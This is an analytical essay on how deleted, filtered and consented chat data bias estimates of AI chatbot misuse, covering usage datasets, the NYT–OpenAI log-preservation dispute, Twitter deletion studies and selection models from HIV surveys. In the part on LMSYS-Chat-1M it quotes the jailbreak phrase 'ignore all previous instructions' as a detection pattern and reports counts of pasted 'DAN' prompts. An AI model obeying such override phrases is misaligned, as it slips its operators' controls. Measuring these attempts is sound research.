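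Anthropic's usage research relies on Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. To protect privacy, Clio withholds groups of similar conversations that come from too few accounts, so a rare kind of misuse by a handful of people could be missing from the results even if Anthropic still had every record. For one edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude at work and elsewhere, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from free and Pro accounts between 4 and 11 August 2025, along with a million API transcripts. The API sample represented about half of API traffic, according to The Decoder. It could not include customers with zero data retention, because they leave no transcripts.

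The way a usage report groups topics can also leave a subject out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports from the two companies don't mention erotic or pornographic content, although journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. The companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation. A particular kind of misuse would be hard to find in these reports for the same reason.

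In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations without giving them the text. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the analysis runs on Anthropic's systems, and researchers receive filtered statistics after reviews that consider privacy, safety and confidential company information. A Stanford team used this pilot to study 249,834 conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) prints the team's instructions to a model for labelling each conversation by how much was at stake, from "ephemeral" to "high_stakes". Researchers could study misuse in the same way, which would make the labelling more independent. But their results would still cover only the conversations that Anthropic had kept, and Anthropic would still review the results before releasing them.

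Companies' transparency reports also give the number of accounts banned for breaking the rules. Unlike a sample of stored chats, this count still includes misuse when the user has deleted the conversation that led to the ban. But it includes only the misuse that the company noticed and acted on. If a company improves its classifier, bans will rise even if misuse doesn't. Turning the count into a rate also requires the number of active accounts over the same period.

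Ban counts alone can't show how much misuse is missing from studies of ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* leaves out banned accounts, but it counts messages, and a banned account may have sent one harmful message or thousands, along with many harmless ones.

### What analysts filter out

Some studies leave out records that fall outside their topic. A company studying how people use AI at work, for example, may keep only work-related conversations. The AI Observatory, a project released in August 2026, lets outsiders see what such a filter removes.

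In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the Observatory, which researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions built from seven existing datasets whose users had consented. It has 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" companies' own usage reports. Longpre, Reuel and colleagues found far more harassment and sexual content in the conversations that a company's work-only filter would drop than in those it would keep.

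At the example service, 400 misuse conversations and 89,100 benign ones remain after deletion. If an analyst then applies a work-only filter that keeps half of the benign conversations but only a tenth of the misuse, 40 of the remaining 44,590 conversations are misuse, or 0.09%. The filter therefore cuts the misuse rate among retained conversations by another four-fifths.

The arithmetic is the same for filtering as for deletion, but an analyst can correct for a filter by labeling a sample of the conversations it removed. Nobody can do that with chats that users have erased. The Observatory's finding shows how strongly an analyst's choices can affect a rate, not how often people delete misuse. The Observatory also lacks conversations from people who refused consent, so its levels of harassment and sexual content may not match those on any one company's service.

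Researchers who work with public data often filter out misuse on purpose. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. It removed those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, which were mainly jailbreak attempts, sexual requests and unclear inputs, and those that met an immediate refusal. This makes sense for studying failures in ordinary use, but an analyst who treated the resulting sample of 100,000 conversations as a picture of everyday AI use would find almost no jailbreaks in it.

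Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), which tests whether a classifier can tell which dataset a chat came from, dropped exact copies within each dataset and opening prompts built from phrases that occurred more than 100 times. Many jailbreaks are copied from other people, so this step probably removes them more often than it removes ordinary questions. If two people paste the same jailbreak, a prevalence estimate should count two attempts.

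### Chats that people agreed to share

Users whose conversations appear in public datasets usually knew that other people might read what they typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models between April and August 2023, on free websites for trying out and comparing AI models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the dataset's 777,453 English conversations for insults, threats, jailbreaks and other abuse.

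The study flagged messages using a list of text patterns for hostility and pressure aimed at the assistant, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and the OpenAI moderation labels that came with the dataset, which mark content such as sexual, violent or hateful text. At least one of the two detectors flagged 4.96% of users' messages, and 6.82% of conversations had a flagged message.

An AI judge checked a sample of the flags and confirmed 82.4% of the jailbreak matches but only 11.5% of the profanity matches, some of which came from fiction or quoted text. After adjusting a narrower set of flags for false matches, Zeng and colleagues put mistreatment of the assistant at 0.90% of messages. For jailbreaks alone, the adjustment lowered the rate from 0.43% to 0.35%. Both jailbreak rates include attempts that failed.

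The 6,403 messages that the detector flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts. People had pasted one version of the well-known "DAN" prompt 191 times, and the cleaning rule in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* would probably have removed a text that common.

One of the researchers also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 that should have been flagged. The sample is far too small to correct the overall rate, but it suggests that the true rate of mistreatment, broadly defined, could be several times higher. Mistreatment of an assistant is also different from misuse. Both detectors would probably miss a polite request for a phishing email, and the first might flag an insult from an annoyed user who intended no harm.

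Zeng and colleagues warn that their rates describe people testing and comparing models, and shouldn't be taken as typical of AI services in general. The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had answered, so the researchers concluded that some models attract more hostile users. Since rates varied thirteenfold between models on a single website, a rate from that website is a poor guide to misuse of ChatGPT or Claude.

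Asking for consent can raise or lower a measured misuse rate. Knowing that researchers will collect the chats should deter someone planning a real crime. But free access to many models also attracts people who enjoy testing limits, and they may not mind being recorded. LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore contain too many playful jailbreaks and too little serious fraud, which a single misuse rate would not show. The sites' operators logged the conversations themselves, so users had less opportunity to delete them afterwards. But before release, the dataset's creators removed conversations with personally identifiable information, which may have excluded some attempts to harass or deceive a named person.

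Whether people consent before or after a conversation also affects what a dataset includes. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats before starting them, in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models through chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Their choice could depend on what they planned to ask, but not on how the chat turned out. ShareChat contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity and then shared through public links, which the researchers found in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. People who share finished chats choose them by content, much as people who delete chats do, and most would not publish a request for malware. However, some share successful jailbreaks to show them off, so ShareChat could overrepresent those.

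*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* used an AI model to label English conversations and found adult or illicit content in 10.4% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 4.6% of those from WildChat and 1.8% of those from ShareGPT. The rate was lowest in ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share after having them. This is weak evidence that the choice lowered the rate, because the datasets also differ in their dates, models and filtering. Some inappropriate examples were removed from ShareGPT during processing, and the WildChat figure comes from a version with 837,989 conversations, about a fifth fewer than the full 1,039,785.

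The full version of the newest WildChat dataset has about 4.8 million conversations collected up to July 2025, but the public release, still called WildChat-4.8M, has only about 3.2 million because a filter removed toxic content. An analyst measuring misuse in the public release would miss much of it. The number of removed conversations can't serve as an estimate of misuse either, because toxicity filters also catch sexual fiction and crude jokes.

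ShareChat has a different imbalance. The version used in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question AI answers, has 129,584 conversations, including 94,086 with ChatGPT and only 911 with Claude. If 0.1% of the Claude conversations were misuse, that would be about one conversation. According to the study, any contrast between ShareChat and WildChat also mixes differences in how the chats were collected with differences in geography and model version.

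A larger recent source is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its figures cover 3.4 million conversations by adults. An AI model labelled each with its main subject, from a list of 28, and health was the most common at 10.2%. The project did not publish a misuse rate with these figures, but a panel like this could provide one for known people over a whole year. That rate would apply to people willing to let a university read their chats, who may misuse ChatGPT less than others do.

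The table sets out what each source leaves out and which way a misuse rate calculated from it would probably err.

| Source | Left out | Likely error in a misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic used by Williams and colleagues | Users who don't share data; Temporary Chats; Enterprise, API, Codex and employee traffic; chats with files | Too low, and further below the rate of attempts because only bad replies count |
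| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Logged-out users; deleted and banned accounts; under-18s; training opt-outs | Too low |
| Claude samples for the Economic Index | API customers with zero data retention; groups of chats from too few accounts | Too low, especially for rare kinds of misuse |
| Ban counts | Misuse the company did not notice or punish | No rate without a count of active accounts |
| AI Observatory | People who did not consent | Unclear |
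| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People who avoid recorded chats; chats with personal information | Probably too high for jailbreaks and too low for serious crime |
| WildChat-4.8M, public release | People who did not consent; chats caught by the toxicity filter | Much too low |
| ShareChat | Every chat that its user did not share publicly | Probably too low, except for jailbreaks people show off |
| Rutgers University's panel | People unwilling to share their chats; under-18s | Probably too low |

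## Evidence that people delete what could incriminate them

None of the studies described so far measured the misuse deletion rate. The most serious attempt to measure something like it came out of a copyright lawsuit. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and other publishers brought similar cases. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for people who haven't paid to read them. The publishers wanted to search stored ChatGPT conversations to find out how often this happens, so the two sides argued about whether the chats users had deleted were like the ones that remained.

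### The paywall hypothetical

At a hearing on 22 January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the *Times*'s paywall, heard about the lawsuit, and asked OpenAI to delete all the searches. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. She did not yet order OpenAI to keep everything.

Wang changed course in May, after the publishers told her that users had deleted a significant volume of conversations. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep and set apart all the ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May refused, and pointed out that OpenAI's argument assumed deleted and retained chats did not differ materially, so that a sample of the retained ones would still be representative.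 In statistical terms, OpenAI was treating the deleted chats as missing completely at random.

In a brief filed a week later, OpenAI (2025) called selective deletion speculative. It said the publishers had not identified any outside user who had read their articles through ChatGPT, let alone one who then deleted the chat. OpenAI also cited *Griffith v. TikTok*, in which a California court found that the plaintiffs had given no reason to think that deleted data differed from the data in a sample.

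The publishers could hardly have produced an example of a deleted chat, since only OpenAI had ever held the text. They could have looked for paywall evasion among the retained chats, but OpenAI complained that they took almost six months to propose a way of sampling them. OpenAI's other main argument was weaker. It said the tens of billions of conversations it had kept were more than enough for a representative sample, but Meng showed that a larger collection does not remove the bias that selective deletion causes.

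OpenAI (2025) made a better point about its API in a formal objection on 3 June. API customers can't delete only the logs that would damage them, because standard logs all expire after 30 days. A sample of standard API logs taken before they expire would therefore be free of selective deletion by users, although it would still exclude customers with zero data retention.

Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he ruled it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He did not find that they do so. A district judge overturns an order like Wang's only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein had to decide whether she could reasonably draw the inference, not how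 many users behave that way.

### A third of the conversations

The publishers also alleged that OpenAI destroyed "roughly 1/3 of all user conversation data" in the month after the *Times* sued (quoted in Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). A consultant, Lillian Dai, calculated this figure by comparing the number of conversations OpenAI said it had deleted with its records of the conversations it still had. Dai's declaration accompanied the News Plaintiffs' *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025).

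OpenAI replied that there were unusually few conversations shortly before New Year's Day 2024. This could raise the share of conversations deleted if deletions did not fall too, perhaps because people were clearing out older chats. Dai's public declaration has the figures blacked out, so outsiders can't check either account.

Even if the one-third figure is correct, it measures only the share of chats deleted, not whether users deleted infringing chats more often than others. The publishers argued that the missing data were the most likely place to find infringement, since people dodging paywalls would set their chats to delete, but this only restates the hypothesis. They also described two spikes of mass deletion, which OpenAI attributed to technical problems. If OpenAI is right, those spikes are not evidence of what users wanted to hide.

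A jump in deletions after news of the lawsuit broke would be some evidence for Wang's hypothetical. Dai could not check for a jump because the OpenAI letter she used covered deletions only from 27 December 2023, the day the *Times* sued.

### Five million rows against five million

In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI suggested comparing two random samples of chats. One would contain only chats it ordinarily keeps, and the other would also include chats it would normally have deleted. The publishers rejected the idea, but Wang endorsed it at a hearing on 27 May and ordered the two sides to begin sampling two days later. OpenAI's *Proposed Order* (2025), filed on 6 June, gave the details.

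The samples would come from a table of ChatGPT conversations between 14 April and 14 May 2025 by people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans whom OpenAI believed to be in the United States. Each row contained a user's prompt and ChatGPT's answer. Wang's order had stopped OpenAI from erasing deleted chats after the usual 30 days, so the table still included chats that users had deleted.

The test sample would be five million rows drawn at random from the whole table. The control sample would be five million rows drawn after excluding Temporary Chats and anything a user had deleted. OpenAI would then search the prompts in both samples for the publishers' names and web addresses and for "paywall" or "pay wall", and give the publishers the number of hits for each term. The preservation order would end if the publishers did not claim a material difference between the samples.

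The publishers objected that the plan would not be statistically reliable (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). The plan does have an obvious weakness, because most of the test sample would be retained rows, just like the control sample.

Suppose that 0.1% of retained rows contain a search term and that 10% of all rows come from deleted or temporary chats. The control sample would have about 5,000 hits. If deleted rows had the same hit rate, the test sample would have about 5,000 too, and the two counts would typically differ by about 100 by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires a gap of about 280 hits. The extra hits must all come from the test sample's 500,000 deleted rows, which would need about 780 hits instead of the expected 500. The plan could therefore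 detect selective deletion only if deleted rows had at least about 1.6 times the hit rate of retained ones.

If OpenAI instead drew five million rows from the deleted pool alone, the same gap of 280 hits would correspond to a ratio of about 1.06. Both designs become less sensitive when hits are rarer. In a later objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant. The table shows the smallest ratio each design would usually detect at those rates, still assuming that 10% of rows are deleted.

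| Hit rate among retained rows | Hits in five million retained rows | Detectable ratio, all rows against retained rows | Detectable ratio, deleted rows against retained rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| 0.006% | 300 | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| 0.001% | 50 | 7.4 | 1.64 |

For estimating a misuse rate, OpenAI's design is better than these ratios suggest, because it directly compares the rate among retained records with the rate among all records. With a 0.1% hit rate, any gap too small to detect would probably be less than 6% of the rate, which few analysts would worry about, but the undetected gap could be more than 60% of the rate if the hit rate were 0.001%.

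Selective deletion as strong as that at the example service would be easy to detect. Misuse there makes up 1% of all conversations but 0.447% of retained ones. Comparing a sample of all conversations with a sample of retained ones would usually reveal the difference, with fewer than 4,000 correctly labelled conversations in each.

These calculations assume that OpenAI draws every row independently, as it proposed. If it sampled whole conversations instead, hits would come in clusters, because someone who mentions the *Times* once often mentions it again. Clusters of four would raise the detectable ratios in the first row of the table to about 2.2 and 1.12.

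Timing could also hide some selective deletion. A user who wrote a chat in May and deleted it in December would count as having kept it, because OpenAI would have drawn the samples long before December.

The result is hard to apply to misuse, mainly because keyword hits don't reliably identify it. A search for "New York Times" in prompts would find people asking about the crossword or citing an article in an essay, but it would miss someone who pasted in half an article without naming the paper and asked for the rest. Even a large difference in hits could mean only that people who discuss the news delete more of their chats.

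### A result that is not public

OpenAI did carry out a comparison. On 9 July 2026, the publishers filed a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of evidence. In it, they say that OpenAI searched its 30-day tables for a sampling exercise under Wang's order of 29 May 2025 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The results of the exercise are blacked out. The public part of the motion also doesn't confirm that OpenAI used the design it had proposed in June, and the docket copy of that proposal is unsigned.

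Inferring the result from the end of the preservation order would be risky. Under OpenAI's proposal, a finding of no difference would have ended the order. But it ended by agreement, and neither side gave a reason in S.D.N.Y.'s *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the New York federal court entered on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats stopped as of 26 September, except for accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers had named.

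The agreement also required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats it had already set aside, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Researchers could use these chats to measure how common misuse is among deleted chats, which misuse studies can't do. If the example service had a similar collection, reviewers could label 2,000 deleted chats and would expect to find about 114 cases of misuse, or 5.7%. Combining that rate with the rate among retained chats and the share of chats deleted would give an overall prevalence of 1%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points.

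OpenAI holds the collection for the lawsuit, however, and Wang said she was "absolutely not" interested in OpenAI handing it to the publishers. The collection may also be incomplete, because the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order, and their motion refers to billions of them. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer and API conversations, and a spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*.

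### A sample that shrank

Another part of the dispute offers rare evidence of how quickly old chats disappear. In August 2025 the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list that OpenAI had given them months earlier. According to the publishers, by the time OpenAI produced the conversations in December, it had replaced more than a million of them, or about 5%, because continuing deletions had removed the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

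These chats were already months or years old when the publishers picked them, so their users had had many chances to delete them and hadn't. The public filings don't show how many of the losses came from users deleting old chats. But if most did, the estimated misuse rate for any past month would depend on when the analyst drew the sample.

Replacing the missing chats restored the sample's size but probably not its original mix. The replacements came from chats that still existed, so if users had been more likely to delete a certain kind of chat, the new sample would contain too few of that kind. The publishers say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web, the ones most likely to draw on current news articles.

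The sample also lost information to redaction. OpenAI first delivered it with about 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses. A keyword search for those terms would miss conversations where they were hidden, even though the conversations are on record. A misuse classifier could similarly miss harassment if a privacy filter had removed the victim's name.

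Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. The publishers say that OpenAI had assembled a collection of 78 million conversations by June 2023 and had removed identifying details from it. That collection may still contain chats that users later deleted. Comparing it with the chats from the same months that remain in the main archive could show which kinds had disappeared, if OpenAI knows how it chose the 78 million.

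### Posts saved before their authors deleted them

Social media research provides more direct evidence about selective deletion, because researchers can save public posts as they appear and later check which ones are gone. Most of this work used Twitter (now X).

In *Tweets Are Forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) followed about 292,000 Twitter users for a week and collected 1.6 million tweets that those users deleted. The deleted tweets differed from those that stayed up in emotional vocabulary, day of the week, the software used to post them and how often they were part of a conversation. The researchers found no substantial differences in the other characteristics they could compare. Some users deleted a tweet and soon posted nearly the same text again, which suggests that they were fixing a typo or rewording it.

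In *Tweet Properly*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2016) read a random sample of ordinary users' deleted tweets to find the ones with an evident cause for regret. They could then predict regrettable tweets from the text and the user's history of deletions, so both content and personal habit seem to matter. This gives only modest support to the idea that people delete what could incriminate them. A person who removes an angry reply may be embarrassed rather than worried about getting caught, and deleting a tweet to correct it has nothing to do with hiding anything.

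Organised abusers provide much stronger evidence. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues uncovered a method of faking Twitter's trending topics. A group of accounts would post the same phrase at almost the same moment and then quickly delete the posts. The phrase still trended, but anyone who searched for it would find few traces of the accounts behind it. The researchers detected the scheme in an archive of Twitter's live feed, which held a random sample of posts and notices of their deletion. They found more than 19,000 fake trends promoted by over 108,000 accounts, and the fakes made up at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

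The attackers deleted close to 100% of these posts, because deletion was part of the attack. A researcher who collected tweets a week later would have concluded that the practice barely existed. However, the study looked for abuse that involved deletion, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all abusive posts people delete.

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) analyzed more than a billion tweet deletions by over 11 million accounts. A small fraction of accounts deleted large numbers of tweets every day. Some did this to get around Twitter's limit on daily posts, and could then publish more than 26,000 tweets in a day. Others belonged to networks that repeatedly liked and unliked posts that were later deleted, which may have distorted the site's rankings.

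The motive in these cases was partly practical. Someone who deletes posts to make room for more is not necessarily hiding them, but the evidence still disappears. Similarly, a fraudster might run hundreds of phishing requests through Temporary Chats just to keep their account tidy, and the retained misuse rate would be the same as if they had done it for fear of the police. A few users like this could also largely determine the misuse deletion rate when it is measured by conversation, even if most misusers never delete anything.

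### Deleted by the user or removed by the platform

Studies that revisit old collections of tweets usually find that many are gone, but users did not necessarily delete them. The platform may have suspended the account, or its owner may have closed it or made it private.

Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, found that collections of tweets on sensitive subjects had lost notably more of their contents than other collections. When he tried to repeat an earlier study of violent political tweets using those that remained, he got significantly different results. Missing tweets can distort measurements of violent language just as deleted records can make estimates of AI misuse too low. The study is weaker evidence about users' motives, because violent tweets can also get an account suspended, which removes its tweets.

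*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) found that account suspensions were the main reason for missing data. Collections of tweets on controversial topics lost more data, and the tweets that remained leaned further to the political left than the original collections. This suggests that platforms cause much of the apparent selective deletion on social media. OpenAI similarly leaves banned accounts out of its usage data.

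Zubiaga (2018), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, tried to retrieve 30 sets of tweets that were up to four years old and contained over 147 million tweets in all. More tweets had disappeared from the older sets, but the text of those that remained was still largely representative of the original collection. This seems at first to contradict the idea that losses are selective.

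The two findings are compatible if the deleted content is rare. At the example service, benign chats make up 99% of conversations before deletion and 99.6% afterwards. An analyst comparing the topics or vocabulary of chats before and after deletion would see almost no change, even though 60% of the misuse had gone. A check has to count a rare category separately, because an overall resemblance between the retained chats and the full set gives little reassurance about that category.

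### Who deletes chatbot conversations

No published study appears to compare deleted chatbot conversations with retained ones, or to measure how often people delete chats for different reasons. OpenAI gave the publishers figures on Temporary Chats and on the share of conversations it had deleted up to March 2025, but the numbers are blacked out in the public motion.

OpenAI's court filings suggest some innocent motives for deleting records. In them, OpenAI describes people using ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows, confidential business plans and questions about a relative's illness, and argues that users have good reasons to control such records. OpenAI offered these as examples of private use and gave no count of how often people delete such chats, so they are no better evidence about rates than Wang's hypothetical. They do suggest, however, that the benign deletion rate could be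 high.

The bias would be smaller if users also deleted many benign conversations. If privacy-minded users at the example service deleted 30% of benign conversations instead of 10%, and the deletion rate for misuse stayed at 60%, misuse would make up 0.57% of the retained conversations instead of 0.447%.

Findings from Twitter may not carry over well to chatbots. Tweets are public, so people delete them to avoid embarrassment or fix typos. Chatbot users have less reason to do either, so privacy or concealment would motivate a larger share of their deletions. But people who believe that nobody reads their chats may never think of deleting them, and people who know that the provider scans conversations as they happen may see little point in deleting them afterwards.

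### Chats in criminal cases

Police and prosecutors have used chatbot conversations that suspects left behind. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, including by asking about explosives. In October 2025, US prosecutors cited ChatGPT prompts when they charged a man with starting a fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. He pleaded not guilty.

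Cases like these show that people don't always delete chats that could be used against them. They can't show how often people delete such chats, because investigators usually find a chat only after something else has led them to a suspect, and only if the text still exists somewhere. Case files therefore leave out people who deleted their chats and were never caught.

Police files can make deletion look much rarer than it is, because police are less likely to obtain deleted chats than kept ones. Suppose 100 people discuss a crime with a chatbot and 60 of them delete the chat. If police obtain all 40 of the kept chats and recover 10 of the deleted ones, only 20% of the chats in their files will be ones that a suspect tried to delete. Counting only cases in which police recovered a deleted chat would make deletion look more common than it is, since everyone in that group deleted something.

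## Selection models and their record in HIV surveys

When nobody has measured how often misusers delete their records, an analyst can try to estimate the rate with a selection model. The economist James Heckman developed these models in the 1970s. They jointly model an outcome and the chance of observing it, so that patterns in the surviving records can reveal something about the missing ones. The test closest to this problem comes from HIV surveys, where people who suspect they are infected may refuse the blood test.

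### Two equations and a correlation

For a yes/no outcome such as misuse, the model gives every conversation two hidden scores:

misuse = 1 if a + b·x + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

kept = 1 if c + k·x + g·z + u > 0, and 0 otherwise

x stands for facts the company has about every conversation, deleted or not, such as the user's plan and country. The instrument, z, changes the chance of deletion but is unrelated to whether the conversation is misuse, so it appears only in the second equation. The error terms, ε and u, cover everything else, and the model assumes they are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst sees the misuse label only when kept = 1.

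The correlation between the two error terms, ρ, represents any selective deletion that x does not explain. If ρ is negative, conversations that are more likely to be misuse than their plan and country suggest are less likely to survive. At the example service, ρ is about −0.55. Meng's correlation for the same service was closer to zero, at −0.16, because his formula uses the yes/no values and this model uses the hidden scores behind them.

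A computer program fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the values of a, b, c, k, g and ρ that make the product of all the records' probabilities as large as possible. For a deleted chat, the probability is that of the second score being below zero. For a surviving misuse chat, it is the probability that both scores are above zero, and for a surviving benign chat, the probability that only the second one is. The analyst then uses the fitted equations to calculate the chance that each deleted chat was misuse, and averages those chances with the labels on the surviving chats.

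If ρ is zero, the two equations are independent. The analyst can fit the misuse equation to the surviving chats alone and assume that a deleted chat was as likely to be misuse as a surviving one with the same plan and country. This is ordinary imputation, and it is correct only if records are missing at random. For the example service, it would give about 0.45%, the same as weighting by country.

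### Why the model needs an instrument

Without x or z, the analyst can choose almost any ρ and still fit the example service's records perfectly.

| Assumed ρ | Prevalence that fits the records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% |
| −0.3 | 0.60% |
| −0.55 | 1.0% |
| −0.75 | 1.9% |

Adding more facts about each conversation can make the software return a single value of ρ even without an instrument, but that value comes from the assumption that the errors follow bell curves. Under that assumption, the misuse rate among surviving chats should change with, say, account age along a particular curve, and the software attributes any departure from that curve to selective deletion. If the errors have another shape, the estimate of ρ can be badly wrong, and the analyst can't check their shape without the missing labels.

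An instrument provides information about the deleted chats. Suppose the company randomly gives half its accounts a delete button next to each chat and puts the button inside a menu for the other half. If people delete misuse more often than other chats, the misuse rate among retained chats should be higher in the group that deletes less, because that group keeps some of the misuse it would otherwise have deleted.

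Even so, an instrument alone does not identify the prevalence. In *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) count six unknowns for a yes/no outcome and a yes/no instrument: the split of records between the two instrument groups, the prevalence, and the chance of retention for misuse and benign records in each group. The data supply only five independent equations. The analyst can identify the prevalence by also assuming that the instrument multiplies the odds of retention by the same factor for misuse and benign records.

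At the example service, each group might have 100,000 conversations, including 1,000 cases of misuse. When the delete button is next to the chat, users delete 60% of misuse and 10% of other conversations. Moving the button to the menu halves the odds of deletion, so those rates fall to 42.9% and 5.3%. Misuse's share of the retained conversations then rises from 0.447% to 0.606%. An analyst who knows how many conversations each group deleted, and who assumes the odds change by the same factor for both kinds of conversation, can solve for the prevalence of misuse and get 1%. The margin of error at this sample size would be about ±0.35 percentage points.

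The Heckman model supplies the missing equation in another way, by assuming that the errors are bell-shaped and that ρ is the same at every value of the instrument. So the shape of the errors still matters, though less, when the analyst has a good instrument.

### HIV tests that people refuse

The Demographic and Health Surveys are national household surveys, and in many of them interviewers offer an HIV test. People who know or suspect they are infected have a reason to refuse, and there is direct evidence that many do. Hogan, Salomon and colleagues (2012), in *National HIV prevalence estimates for sub-Saharan Africa*, cite a study that followed people in Malawi over time. Among those who knew an earlier result, people who had tested positive were 4.6 times less likely to agree to another test.

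In Zambia's 2007 survey, 28% of the 7,146 eligible men and 23% of the 7,408 eligible women did not take part in testing. *Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) used the identity of the interviewer as its main instrument. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take a test, but which interviewer someone gets should not affect whether they have HIV. If people who refuse are infected more often, persuasive interviewers should find a higher rate of HIV among those they test, because they test some people who would have refused other interviewers.

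In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015) reported a prevalence of 12% among men who were tested. Ordinary imputation left the estimate at 12%, but the selection model raised it to 21%, which implies that about 53% of the men who refused the test were infected. The estimated correlation, ρ, was −0.75 for men (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.18). The researchers found no such correlation for women.

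*Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies* (Geneletti, Mason and Best, 2011), a commentary on the Zambian study, objects that the estimated correlation, ρ, depends completely on the choice of instrument and the assumed distributions. A statistically significant ρ therefore doesn't prove that people with HIV avoided the test, because different assumptions could produce a different ρ from the same data.

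Hogan and colleagues tried the method on 24 surveys and could use it on only 12. Three surveys lacked the necessary interviewer or test records. In another three, the researchers could not separate the effects of interviewer and region. The other six excluded surveys produced an estimate of ρ above 0.9 or below −0.9, which the researchers took as a sign that the data had not determined it. Among the 12 usable surveys, the corrected prevalence was above the measured one in 10 for men and 11 for women, though the difference from ordinary imputation was statistically significant only for men in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Zambia. The confidence intervals were on average 4.5 times as wide as those from imputation. For Zambian men, the interval ran from 13.7% to 29.7%.

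In their *Online Technical Appendix*, the researchers also simulated data in which ρ was zero and half the interviewers were especially good at persuading people with HIV to be tested. People with HIV were then overrepresented among those tested, so the measured prevalence was too high, and the selection model's estimate was even higher. Persuasive interviewers had found more HIV, and the model extrapolated from this to a still higher prevalence among the people who refused. Even in the most extreme simulation, the error was smaller than the Zambian correction, so this effect probably doesn't explain that correction.

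### Replications that agree and disagree

Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, independently repeated the Zambian analysis and estimated HIV prevalence among men at 20.1%, close to the original 21%. This shows that the calculation is reproducible, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate is correct, because both teams used the same survey, instrument and assumptions about the errors, and neither could test the men who had refused.

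Their other results were less consistent. For men in Swaziland (now Eswatini), the original procedure raised the estimate from 19.7% to 26.6%, while an alternative that followed the stages of the survey more closely raised it to 23.9%. Lesotho allowed a rare outside check because participation among men rose from 71% in 2004 to 88% in 2009. If infected men had been avoiding the test in large numbers, measured prevalence should have risen as more men took part, unless HIV had become less common in the meantime. Measured prevalence stayed at about 19%. The selection model made little correction to the 2004 figure, which is consistent with that result, but a somewhat larger one in 2009, when fewer men were missing. Clark and Houle had trouble getting the model to converge for 2009 because so few people had gone untested.

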